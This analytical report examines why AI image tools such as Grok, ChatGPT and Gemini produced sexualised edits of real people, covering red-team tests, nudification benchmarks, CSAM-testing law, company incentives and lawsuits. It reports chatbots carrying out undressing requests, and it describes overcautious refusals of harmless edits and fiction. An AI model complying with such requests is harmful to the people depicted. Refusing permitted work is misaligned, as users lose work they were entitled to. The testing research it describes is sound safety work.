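The result doesn't establish that a patch worked or that xAI did nothing, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of the size it observed. A patch that cut the failure rate to 10% would have been obvious even with 43 requests, because Grok would have carried out only about four of them.

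Even if the drop were convincing, its cause would be uncertain unless the testers sent the same requests both times. A company can avoid this problem by testing the old and new versions side by side on the same requests, which outsiders usually can't do.

### Comparing the chatbots

Outside tests support a rough ranking with Grok below its main rivals, but they do not settle whether ChatGPT or Gemini is safer.

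| Test | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED, December 2025 | Simple requests to put clothed women into bikinis | ChatGPT and Gemini both complied; no counts |
| Reuters, January 2026 | Sexualised edits of the reporters' own photographs, often with a statement that the person had not consented | Grok complied with 45 of 55, then 29 of 43; ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all |
| WIRED, June 2026 | Pictures of a giant man holding women captive | ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused; Gemini refused one request and carried out another |
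| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 1,980 edits per system with openly unsafe instructions, across 11 subjects | Gemini allowed 12.9%, OpenAI 18.4%, Alibaba's online service 92.8%, and Alibaba's model without safeguards 100% |

WIRED's December finding, included in Ding and colleagues' map of the technologies behind NCII, seems to conflict with the Reuters result a month later. OpenAI and Google may have tightened their filters in between, or what the Reuters reporters said about consent may have made their requests easier to refuse. The replies fit the second explanation, since ChatGPT objected to editing someone's picture without consent and Llama mentioned harm to a survivor of sexual violence.

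A paired test would separate the two explanations. The tester would send each photograph and edit request twice, once with a statement that the person pictured had not consented and once without it. If a chatbot refused only the version with the statement, its safeguard would depend on users admitting that they lacked consent.

The rivals' perfect scores also do not rule out occasional failures. Reuters did not report how many requests it sent to each rival. If each received all 98, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, though that is far better than Grok's result.

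Yang and colleagues ran much larger tests. None of their instructions specifically asked for undressing, but one additional experiment is still relevant. Their main test used pictures chosen to represent risky subjects such as violence and hate, including harmless pictures on those themes. They then repeated the nine instructions with 200 ordinary photographs. Google's editor refused 88.8% of the unsafe instructions, about the same as in the main test, but OpenAI's refused only 68.5%, down from 81.6%. Nudification usually starts with an ordinary photograph, so a test that relies on pictures of risky subjects may make an editor seem safer against it than it is.

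The ordinary photographs also made over-refusal look less serious. In the main test, Google's editor refused 14.0% of harmless edits and OpenAI's refused 11.5%. With the ordinary photographs, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. Both editors still refused about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe picture less harmful by blurring it or toning it down. A company should publish how often its editor allows harmful edits and how often it refuses harmless ones, because an editor that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero on the first measure.

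### Benchmarks for undressing

Researchers have begun to build tests specifically for nudification, but few of these tests cover the large chatbots. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 155 face-swapping services, in which 70% complied with requests to put a face on a nude image and the rest refused because of some safeguard. The paper also mentions SafeGen-Bench, which tests video generators with pictures and prompts that are harmless separately but can produce something harmful together. Three of its ten categories cover celebrities, privacy and sexual content.

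Mai and colleagues consider reliable testing for nudification an open problem, because nudification combines ordinary editing operations. A useful image editor has to change clothes and fill in missing parts of a picture, and neither ability looks dangerous on its own.

In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) used generated pictures of clothed adults instead of pictures of real people. They made 648 pictures covering two genders, 27 nationalities and four everyday settings, with three pictures for each combination. They scored each edited picture on whether it was sexualised, looked natural and still resembled the original person.

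They used the benchmark to test tools that add invisible noise to a photograph to stop AI editors from altering it. The best tool scored 0.951 out of 1 for preventing sexualised output, but only when the defender knew exactly which part of the picture the attacker would edit. In other conditions its score fell as low as 0.283. The attacks used an older open model, so the scores can't be applied to ChatGPT or Grok. A company could still test its own editor before launch by asking it to undress the same synthetic people. If the editor refused in all 648 cases, the true failure rate for that type of request would probably be below 0.5%.

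Companies publish little about tests of this kind. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model or system card, but Grok Imagine did not. Three of the nine cards reported tests for explicit content, and only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed child safety and CSAM in detail. The study covered DALL-E 3 but not the image generators that later replaced it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's cards for those generators do report some tests involving children. Kale and colleagues note that companies may have safeguards they have not documented publicly.

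### Why testing for CSAM is different

In the United States, a company can't test its own model by asking it for CSAM. Kale and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, explain that deliberately generating such material is illegal there, even for a safety test.

American law leaves some room for entirely synthetic images. Mai and colleagues describe a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that protected them unless they were obscene or showed an identifiable child. Testers can hardly rely on that exception, because whether a picture is obscene depends partly on community standards and artistic value, and nobody can judge that until the picture exists.

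No group has both the legal authority and the means to test whether a model produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers have the models and the engineers but cannot legally generate CSAM. Reporting hotlines can legally hold it but cannot legally test whether a model produces it. Police can do both, according to Kale and colleagues, but may lack the money or technical skill. This testing can also traumatise the people who do it.

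Some developers therefore avoid such testing entirely. Others use substitutes. They may test separately whether a model draws adult nudity and whether it draws children, or look for a harmless combination that the model never saw in training. Kale and colleagues trained image models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of other people with glasses. About 0.1% of the output showed a blonde person wearing glasses when the training set had 750 pictures of glasses, and 1.5% did when it had 1,000. In a similar experiment with black hair, 250 pictures of glasses were enough for the combination to appear more than a quarter of the time, because the researchers used a sampling method designed to bring it out. The risk that a test finds can therefore depend heavily on how hard the tester tries to produce the combination.

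A good result on a harmless substitute also doesn't guarantee a good result on abusive material. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent the two differently, and that offenders may use methods the researchers did not simulate. Other researchers look for signs of abuse in a model's internal activity without letting it produce a picture. So far they have mostly used this to identify add-ons specialised for abuse, which is a different task from measuring how often a general-purpose editor would comply with abusive requests.

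These legal limits explain very little about the failures involving images of adults. The Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and any of the companies could have done the same with consenting staff. Testing protections for celebrities is harder, because they have not consented. But a tester can ask a chatbot to put a famous actress in lingerie and see whether it refuses, without publishing anything, and US federal law on NCII of adults covers distributing it, not creating it. Some state laws go further, so a company would still need legal advice.

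### British and American moves to allow testing

The risk of prosecution had prevented AI developers in Britain from testing whether their models could generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government said that developers therefore "cannot identify when safeguards fail". In November 2025 it proposed letting ministers authorise developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests. The law has since passed, but nobody can use it yet.

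The proposal covered extreme pornography and NCII as well as CSAM, according to a Home Office minister's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). That could make it easier to test safeguards for celebrities, because authorised testers would not need the agreement of everyone whose likeness they used.

The same bill created an offence of possessing or supplying an AI image generator made for child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Without an exception, the offence could also have covered researchers who study them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers can permit suitable organisations to possess these generators for testing.

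The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). But Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November that the testing defence was not yet in force. Ministers must first make regulations, and the government had promised to consult experts on how to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported when the plan came out that some campaigners thought the government should do more. A legal defence permits testing but doesn't require it, so a company that would rather not know how its model behaves can still choose not to test it. All five companies in these cases are American, so British authorisation would not protect tests that their staff run in the United States.

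Mai and colleagues found that the United States has no equivalent exemption. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) urged AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith. They recognised that such a promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges, and recommended that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, provide legal protection for testing models for illegal content. Kale and colleagues want Congress and regulators to let vetted institutions do such testing in secure conditions, but acknowledge that this would need careful rules to prevent misuse and leaks.

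### What a good test would still miss

A test before launch estimates how often a product fails, but the number of victims also depends on how many people try to abuse it. The Grok account's output rose fourteenfold after Musk posted his bikini picture, which no set of test requests could have predicted. A company whose product fails 80% of the time should delay the launch however many attempts it expects, but forecasts of use matter more when the failure rate is low. A product that fails 0.1% of the time would produce ten abusive pictures from 10,000 attempts, but 1,000 if a trend brought a million attempts. Limits on how many pictures each user can make, or a way to switch off public replies quickly, would help with a surge that testers had not foreseen.

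Users also change their requests once they learn what a filter blocks. Kale and colleagues warn that this quickly makes fixed benchmarks for CSAM out of date. People who make NCII of adults adapt too, as they did after Grok's January patches. A company therefore has to keep adding new requests to its test while repeating the old ones.

The company also decides what counts as a failure. xAI's published tests left out the pictures Grok made, and OpenAI's March 2025 test counted erotic images as failures, so an edit that put someone in a bikini could pass even if the testing was honest.

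Independent researchers can make the same mistake. Before BODYBENCH, developers of photo-protection tools often measured how much the noise they added to a photo changed the edited picture, pixel by pixel. Qiwei and colleagues found that one standard measure was almost unrelated to whether the person ended up nude (correlation −0.16). A tool could score well by changing the background even if the woman still ended up nude.

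## Why companies loosened safeguards

Most of these failures were easy to find, and the companies already knew about several of them, so ignorance explains little. Five other explanations are plausible. A company may have wanted to win users from rivals, built its brand on refusing fewer requests, or sincerely believed that over-refusal harms expression. It may also have had too few safety staff, or staff too divided to stop a launch, or it may have relied on fixing problems after release. These explanations overlap, because a company can also profit from a belief it sincerely holds. The table lists the best-supported explanation for each case.

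| Case | Best-supported explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Patching later | Microsoft's public replies did not explain why it kept the tool online |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Belief that over-refusal harms expression | The belief also suited OpenAI commercially |
| Gemini photo editing, 2025 | Winning users from OpenAI | Much of the evidence is about timing |
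| Meta's celebrity chatbots, 2024–25 | Winning users, weakly supported | Court filings record what Zuckerberg wanted, not why |
| Sora's characters and dead celebrities, 2025 | Patching later | OpenAI also defended some of the videos as free expression |
| Grok, 2025–26 | Winning users, helped by a brand for refusing less | Many of the sources are unnamed former employees |

### Winning users from rivals

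The best direct evidence of a growth motive comes from xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that after Musk left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. Two people told them that he championed a new measure in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Within weeks xAI released Ani, its flirtatious companion character, and it instructed its other companions to revive any conversation that stalled.

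This measure of time spent gives a stronger reason to offer companions than to allow bikini edits, because an evening with Ani adds thousands of seconds and a one-line request under a stranger's photograph adds almost none. The edits would have shown up in X's own traffic. On 6 January 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images.

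David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, thinks the growth motive is common across the industry. He told the Post that most companies at first avoided realistic pictures of real people, but were now dropping those limits while "trying to demonstrate that their user bases are really growing". Harris knows the industry well but did not witness the recent decisions. The argument for this motive at Google is that the company was trying to catch up with ChatGPT when it released Nano Banana. Growth explains Microsoft's behavior less well, because Copilot Designer's filters were strict enough to annoy users and Microsoft kept adding blocks, although it also kept advertising the product.

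### How many users the image tools brought

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all grew quickly when their image tools became popular, but other things changed at the same time.

| Product and period | Reported growth | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, late March 2025 | App downloads up 11% and weekly users up 5% in a week | Much better pictures and looser rules |
| Gemini, late August to early September 2025 | More than 10 million new users in about nine days | A better editor, free to everyone, that accepted photographs of real people |
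| Grok, 1–19 January 2026 | Average daily downloads up 72% on the same days of December | The undressing trend and worldwide publicity |

Altman gave the most famous number, which is larger than any of these, on 31 March 2025, during the craze for Studio Ghibli pictures. He said ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour. *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports that it had needed five days to reach its first million after its launch in 2022. The weekly figures in the table, from the research firm Sensor Tower, are a better guide because Altman's number describes a record hour at the peak of the craze. Reuters' *Ghibli-style AI art frenzy pushes ChatGPT to record user surge* (2025) also gives the firm's estimate that revenue from in-app purchases rose 6% that week.

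Better pictures probably account for most of that growth. People were turning family photographs into cartoons, which OpenAI's old rules on public figures, hateful symbols and racial features would not have prevented. The craze did depend on one permissive rule, which let users imitate the styles of whole studios. OpenAI allowed this to support fan work, according to The Decoder. A stricter copyright rule could therefore have stopped the craze, but a stricter rule on sexual images of real people would have made almost no difference. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says the "biblical demand" for ChatGPT-4o's Ghibli memes* credited the surge especially to the tool's "unhinged and unrestricted nature", but that was one writer's impression.

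Nano Banana is harder to assess. 9to5Google (2025) reported 10 million new users and 200 million edited images, while Storyboard18's *Nano Banana effect* (2025) reported 23 million new users by 9 September. TechCrunch's *Gemini overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* cited estimates from the research firm Appfigures that the Gemini app was downloaded 12.6 million times in the first half of September and 8.7 million times in all of August, which means the daily rate roughly tripled.

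Users praised how easily the new editor made complex and realistic changes, and many turned themselves into lifelike 3D figurines. Google had to relax its rule on identifiable people to offer this. But a tool can let users make figurines of themselves and still refuse to put a stranger in a bikini. The published figures don't show how many people came for bikini edits, but they seem unlikely to have made up much of the 23 million.

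Looser rules are a more likely cause of Grok's rise in downloads, which came during the undressing trend. That trend depended on Grok allowing such edits. Dodds reports in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that Grok climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps to sixth place in the United States by early February.

Even so, the trend can't explain the whole 72%. News coverage introduced Grok to new people, some of whom may have downloaded it out of curiosity. X's paywall may also have increased downloads, because people who didn't pay could still make pictures for free in the separate app. Musk credited Grok's "up-to-the-second information". Downloads also don't show whether people kept using the app.

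A chatbot can grow quickly with stricter filters than Grok's, as Gemini has. Gemini refused every request in the Reuters test of January 2026. Its monthly users rose from 400 million in May 2025 to 900 million a year later and passed a billion in August 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026). Grok had about 117 million in March 2026, according to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. Google can promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, so Gemini may have grown even though its strict filters drove some users away.

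Adult material as a whole may matter far more to Grok than undressing does. Two former xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic involved pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or similar activity, The Information reported in June 2026 (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Some people used Grok's coding model for this, apparently because it was cheaper, and the reliance on adult content led to objections inside the company, according to Herald Business.

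If the estimate is right, xAI had a strong commercial reason to allow sexual material, but a much weaker one to allow sexual pictures of real people. Role-play involves no photograph, and many of the images may show invented adults. xAI could probably have kept most of that traffic while refusing to undress people in uploaded photos.

### The French prosecutors' theory

In March 2026, Paris prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that someone may have deliberately created the Grok controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. They pointed to the planned stock-market listing of the company formed by merging xAI with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They said X was "clearly losing momentum" at the time, in a statement quoted in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”* (Petrequin,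 2026).

Le Monde reported that prosecutors read several of Musk's posts as encouragement to make non-consensual images. In those posts, he seemed delighted by Grok's ability to undress people and shared the picture of himself in a bikini. BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) cites Le Monde's account alongside the 72% rise in downloads.

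X's French lawyer was not immediately available to comment on the theory. Musk had already called the investigation's earlier summons and search of X's French offices in February a "political attack". Petrequin cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department refused to help and accused France of trying to regulate an American business through a criminal case. Musk welcomed that report, saying "This needs to stop."

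Prosecutors summoned Musk to an interview on 20 April, but he did not attend. In May they opened a judicial investigation, which put judges in charge, and asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The case also covers Holocaust denial, alleged manipulation of X's algorithm and alleged complicity in spreading CSAM, so the request does not show how much weight the judges will give to the theory about share value.

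Musk's posts increased the number of images, and he boasted about Grok's rise in the app stores. But for the theory to be true, someone must also have wanted the scandal itself and expected investors to value the extra attention more than they feared bans and lawsuits. SpaceX bought xAI only after the abuse had peaked, but that timing doesn't rule out the theory, because Musk ran both companies and a higher value for xAI could have improved its terms in the merger.

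A simpler explanation fits the same facts. Musk could have encouraged the trend because he wanted more people to use Grok, disliked restrictions and found it funny, without any plan for the share price. Messages about the listing from December or early January would help distinguish the two explanations, but so far the public evidence is mainly his posts and the timing.

### A brand built on refusing less

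xAI sold Grok as a chatbot that refused less. From the outset it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", in a line that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, quotes in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. Jones alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product" and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). In the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, he also accuses the company of putting growth and engagement ahead of safety. Musk's companies did not respond to a request for comment.

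Virginia's lawsuit adds less evidence about motive than its language suggests, because it relies heavily on published journalism, as does a similar case filed by Oregon. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, likewise writes that the company removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for "speed, edginess, and market value". She supports "market value" with a link to Le Monde's report on the French suspicion. Treating the lawsuits, her article and the original reporting as separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence several times.

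This explanation fits only xAI. OpenAI presented its March 2025 change as a matter of precision and kept its ban on erotic images. Meta and Google said their policies already prohibited the worst pictures their products made, which does not promote those products as permissive.

A brand like Grok's also makes safeguards harder to add later, because it attracts the users most likely to object to them. For *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, Novak (2026) obtained 153 of the 873 complaints about Grok on file with the FTC. One subscriber wrote in May 2026 that Grok now blocked videos every time, even with pictures and prompts that had worked weeks earlier, and called it a "bait and switch". Another claimed there had been a "mass cancellation". Novak could not verify the complaints, and people who write to a regulator are not typical customers. Still, a company that had always been strict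 would have disappointed fewer of the people who complained.

### The belief that over-refusal harms expression

Jang's post is the best direct evidence for this explanation. OpenAI also followed her argument even where doing so made it look inconsistent or timid. It loosened its rules on public figures and offensive symbols, but kept strict rules on erotic images and initially required living people's consent before Sora could depict them. If free expression had been only an excuse for growth, OpenAI would have had little reason to be so selective.

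Musk may also sincerely believe in free expression. CNN's source described him complaining about "over-censoring" in private, so the phrase was not just marketing. But that belief can't explain why xAI tested so little, because someone who wants adults to be free to make what they like can still check whether the tool makes sexual images of children. It also doesn't explain Meta's lingerie pictures well, since Meta said it wanted to prevent them.

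The belief that image filters are too strict is worth considering, whatever the motives of the people who hold it. A satirist may need to depict a recognisable politician, and a news site may need to illustrate a story about war crimes or show readers how convincing a fake can look. Painters and sculptors have made nudes for thousands of years. An overcautious filter blocks such work regardless of its purpose, and users may have no one to appeal to.

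Adults also have a reasonable claim to make lawful sexual or violent fiction for themselves. One person who complained to the FTC had used Grok for creative writing since December. By May it was refusing to write scenes in which a character planned a kidnapping or stole a college fund, and its replies included lectures about morality. Those refusals protected nobody, and a company that tightens a filter after a scandal can easily affect users like this one, who had nothing to do with the abuse.

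A rule against sexual pictures of real people who have not consented would still allow nearly all of these uses. The kidnapping scene has no real victim, and the war-crimes story does not need a stranger's holiday photograph. A strict consent rule would block some satire, such as the naked caricatures cartoonists have long drawn to mock rulers. A company could allow an obvious cartoon of a naked head of state and still refuse a photorealistic version. It would sometimes misjudge borderline pictures, but that is much less harmful than letting anyone make nude images of a classmate.

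Some complaints also show that demand for a use doesn't prove it is harmless. A user in Texas wanted to make completely explicit and "uncensored" deepfakes but insisted that they never wanted to abuse anything. Another user alleged that Grok had produced pictures of a child being harmed and of the user naked without being asked.

### Too few safety staff, or staff too far apart

xAI's two- or three-person AI safety team is the best-known evidence here, but the division between xAI and X probably mattered more. X's safety staff struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI, and X's official risk assessments had a similar gap. X had published three annual reports on its risks under EU law, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

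Microsoft had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since Shane Jones's first report went to a security team that closed it within a day. At a better-organised company, the report might have reached someone who could reproduce the fault in December.

But staffing can't be the main explanation for either company. Managers at X received repeated warnings, and more safety staff might only have added to them. Jones took his case to Microsoft's senior leaders and board, but the company didn't withdraw the tool. At Meta, senior safety staff had raised written objections about its AI companions. Google and OpenAI had far larger safety operations and still released image editors that altered photos to show women in bikinis.

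A company also chooses how many safety staff to hire. After the scandal, xAI advertised several safety jobs, including one for building models to detect abuse and protect children. It could have advertised them a year earlier, so the small team partly resulted from the company's priorities and can't fully explain them.

### Patching later

Altman gave the clearest statement of this approach of releasing first and patching later when he said OpenAI could "do more than just theorize" once people were using Sora. Musk said xAI would fix unexpected results at once. Microsoft's and Meta's actions also fit this approach. Microsoft blocked particular words after journalists published what those words produced, and Meta withdrew the Instagram feature in Muse Image.

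Releasing a product first and patching it later is sensible when nobody can predict a fault and the company can undo the damage. A company loses little if it learns only after launch that its generator draws clocks badly. Copyrighted characters are an intermediate case, since a studio can sue and recover money. A later patch can protect other people from fake nudes, but it can't undo the harm to a woman whose friends have already seen one of her.

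Pennsylvania's attorney general, who joined dozens of others in a letter about such abuse, called users' behaviour "all too predictable". "You shouldn’t wait for a car crash to put up guardrails," he said, according to his office.

Grok's case is worse because xAI seems to have had part of the fix already. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, points out that X was labeling some of Grok's pictures as not safe for work and hiding them until a user clicked. The same system could have stopped the Grok account from posting those pictures. The detector often made mistakes, so it would have missed some pictures and blocked some harmless ones. But xAI did not need new technology, which makes it less plausible that the company was honestly planning to learn from real-world use.

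Two releases don't fit well with the explanation that companies launch first and patch later. OpenAI tested its March 2025 rules on thousands of conversations before launch, and Google brought back generated pictures of people in stages in August 2024. Both companies expected to make changes afterwards, but neither relied on the public to find the obvious faults.

### A simple cost model

A company that thinks only about its own interests gains from a launch with loose safeguards when

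G > pL + D

Here G is the value of the extra use from loose safeguards, p is the chance of a legal penalty, L is the size of that penalty, and D is damage to the company's brand. Harm to victims is not a term in the formula. However many people are harmed, the harm affects the result only if victims or regulators take the company to court, which raises p or L, or if customers and investors hear about it and leave, which raises D.

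Consider two hypothetical companies that face the same 10% chance of a $500 million penalty, which gives an expected cost of $50 million.

| | Company behind its rivals, with an edgy brand | Company that sells mainly to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Value of extra use (G) | $200 million | $50 million |
| Expected penalty (pL) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Brand damage (D) | $20 million | $300 million |
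| Gain or loss from a loose launch | Gain of $130 million | Loss of $300 million |

The first company has a larger G partly because it is small. Ten million extra users would have increased Grok's monthly audience by 9% in March 2026, but Gemini's by only about 1% that spring. Investors can raise G further by paying for expected growth. An analyst quoted in *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributed 71% of SpaceX's roughly $2 trillion value to AI. If stronger growth at Grok raised the AI portion by 0.1%, shareholders would gain about $1.4 billion, whereas subscriptions to Grok and X brought in only about $365 million in all of 2025. Most of the AI value may depend on things other than Grok, but the comparison shows why a company might care more about its chart position than about subscriptions.

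The same company has a smaller D because its customers expect it to be rude, and people who dislike that have already gone elsewhere. A supplier to banks and hospitals may lose a contract over a single headline. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to offer erotica to verified adults after investors and its own teams raised concerns about safety measures, and that Grok had already alarmed investors. One company's scandal can therefore raise D for its rivals.

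To deter the first company through penalties alone, a government would have to raise the chance of a penalty from 10% to more than 36%, or the penalty from $500 million to more than $1.8 billion. The Justice Department's refusal to help the French investigators made a penalty in that case less likely.

### The model applied to xAI and Microsoft

The model fits much of what xAI did. It predicts that a company behind its rivals will launch with loose safeguards and, once a scandal raises p and D, will tighten the most visible part of the product first. xAI's restrictions worked better on the public Grok account than in its app and website, where pictures stayed private unless users shared them, though technical difficulties may explain some of that difference. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", which would also fit the model, but the paywall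 greatly reduced the number of pictures.

xAI's brand damage probably grew after SpaceX bought it, because a company that wants public investors has more to lose. *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) describes the filing in which SpaceX told investors that Grok's explicit modes could bring "heightened risks" and "reputational harm". Complaints to the FTC about tighter moderation date from the weeks around that filing, shortly before the June listing. That timing supports the model, though investigations were also under way and could have had the same effect through p.

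Microsoft's behavior is harder for the model to explain. Because Microsoft sells to businesses, the model predicts that it would protect its brand by withdrawing Copilot Designer once an engineer had warned its leaders, but it kept the tool online. The model could still fit if business customers paid little attention to a consumer image tool and D was small until journalists wrote about it. Microsoft's habit of patching within days of bad press supports this explanation. However, anyone can make the model fit by choosing D afterwards, and the model still does not explain why Microsoft kept the app's "Everyone" rating.

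The model also treats a company as one person who knows all the costs and revenue. In practice, an executive may gain from this quarter's growth and leave before a court imposes a penalty, while the safety staff who predicted the problem have no vote on the decision. Companies also guess wrong. Meta withdrew Muse Image's Instagram feature after three days, so it probably underestimated the backlash. Some people also care about expression or victims for their own sake, which a formula of costs and revenue leaves out.

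A company can also overestimate G by counting everyone who comes for the new image tool, when it should count only the use it would lose by adding the safeguard. Suppose that nine-tenths of the first company's $200 million would come in even if its editor refused to undress people. G would then be $20 million, less than the $70 million in expected penalties and brand damage, so the company should add the safeguard even if it cared nothing about the victims. The growth of ChatGPT and Gemini suggests that the share may be at least nine-tenths for ordinary image editing. xAI may have believed that its users were different, or it may never have separated the use it would lose from the total.

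## Lawsuits, regulators and new bans

A penalty deters a company from launching a tool with weak safeguards only if the company expects to pay it, and in early December 2026 xAI still had reason to doubt that it would. X had left Grok out of the risk reports that EU law requires. Two US states, a city and several victims had sued over Grok's images, but apparently no court had decided whether the company broke the law. A new EU ban covers tools before release, but it was only a few days old.

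### Risk assessments before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, including X, to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. X left Grok out of its three annual reports. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two for a forthcoming study and concluded that X should have included Grok, because it was either part of X's service or a related system. X could argue that a chatbot made by another company was not part of its platform. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right for the @Grok account, which posted pictures directly into X's threads, but is less clear for Grok's separate app and website, which produced the most explicit material.

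Even a report that covered Grok might have missed the danger to children, who can appear in Grok's pictures without having an account. Vergnolle found that X treated the protection of minors mainly as checking ages and limiting what children could access.

The European Commission's investigation is still pending. Vergnolle sees it as a test of the whole Act, because CSAM is the most clearly illegal kind of content. She also notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the Act less.

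The relevant safeguards in the EU's AI Act originally covered only general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Tech Policy Press pointed out that even the companies making those models could choose whether to assess the risk of non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce users' exposure to content that is already criminal. The regulator, Ofcom, required a wide range of websites to assess those risks by 16 March 2025, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). That was nine months before X added its edit button. Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok's images in January 2026 and does not appear to have announced a decision.

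A newer British case bears more directly on the timing of a launch. On 6 October 2026, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Meta had failed to adequately assess the risks of Instagram's Instants feature before releasing it. Instants is not one of the image generators in these cases, and Ofcom may find that Meta complied. But if it rules against Meta, other companies will know that an inadequate assessment can be a breach even if no one has been harmed. Such a breach is also easier to prove than a high failure rate, because Ofcom can ask for the assessment and check its date.

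A company can complete the paperwork on time and still reach a conclusion that suits it. In the same report, X gave the spread of CSAM a low rating and called the subject a "highly adversarial area".

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's sexual images, as Stanciuc reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). They sued SpaceX, X and two companies formerly called xAI and now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both cases are pending.

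The states sued under consumer-protection law, so much of the argument is about what the companies told people. Virginia alleges that they misrepresented their safeguards, exaggerated how well they enforced them and intentionally concealed risks, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). In January, for example, X announced that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Virginia calls X's statements about this misleading because users could still make such pictures in the app and on the website, according to the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The companies could reply that the announcement was about the Grok account on X. A court would then have to decide whether ordinary users would have understood that.

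Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice. This claim matters more for future launches because it would make such a launch unlawful even if the advertising was honest. If misleading promises were the only offence, a company could escape liability by promising nothing, or by openly advertising that its tool undresses people. Oregon separately alleges that the companies failed to disclose significant defects they knew about.

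Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each willful violation. Oregon law allows up to $25,000, and the state plans to specify its demand at trial. The total depends mostly on how a court counts:

| If the court counted | Virginia's maximum | Oregon's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 misleading statements | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| One violation for each of 1,000,000 users | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

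These counts are hypothetical. The total in the first row would barely affect SpaceX, while the total in the second would exceed the $1.8 billion needed to deter the hypothetical company with an edgy brand. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. That suggests a total closer to the one in the first row, unless the court also counts every consumer who received the same false assurance.

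Both states also want the companies to give up any gains from the alleged violations. That could deter companies from launching with weak safeguards better than a modest fine, because it would remove the profit. But the states would have to show which subscriptions or other revenue came from the violations and which the companies would have earned anyway. They have also asked for court orders against further violations, and an order could require changes to the product.

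SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. This is a weak explanation of what happened in December and January, when most abusive requests were not disguised. It also only partly answers the states, because users' misconduct doesn't make a company's assurance true. That misconduct may still help the company if it promised only that such pictures were against its rules.

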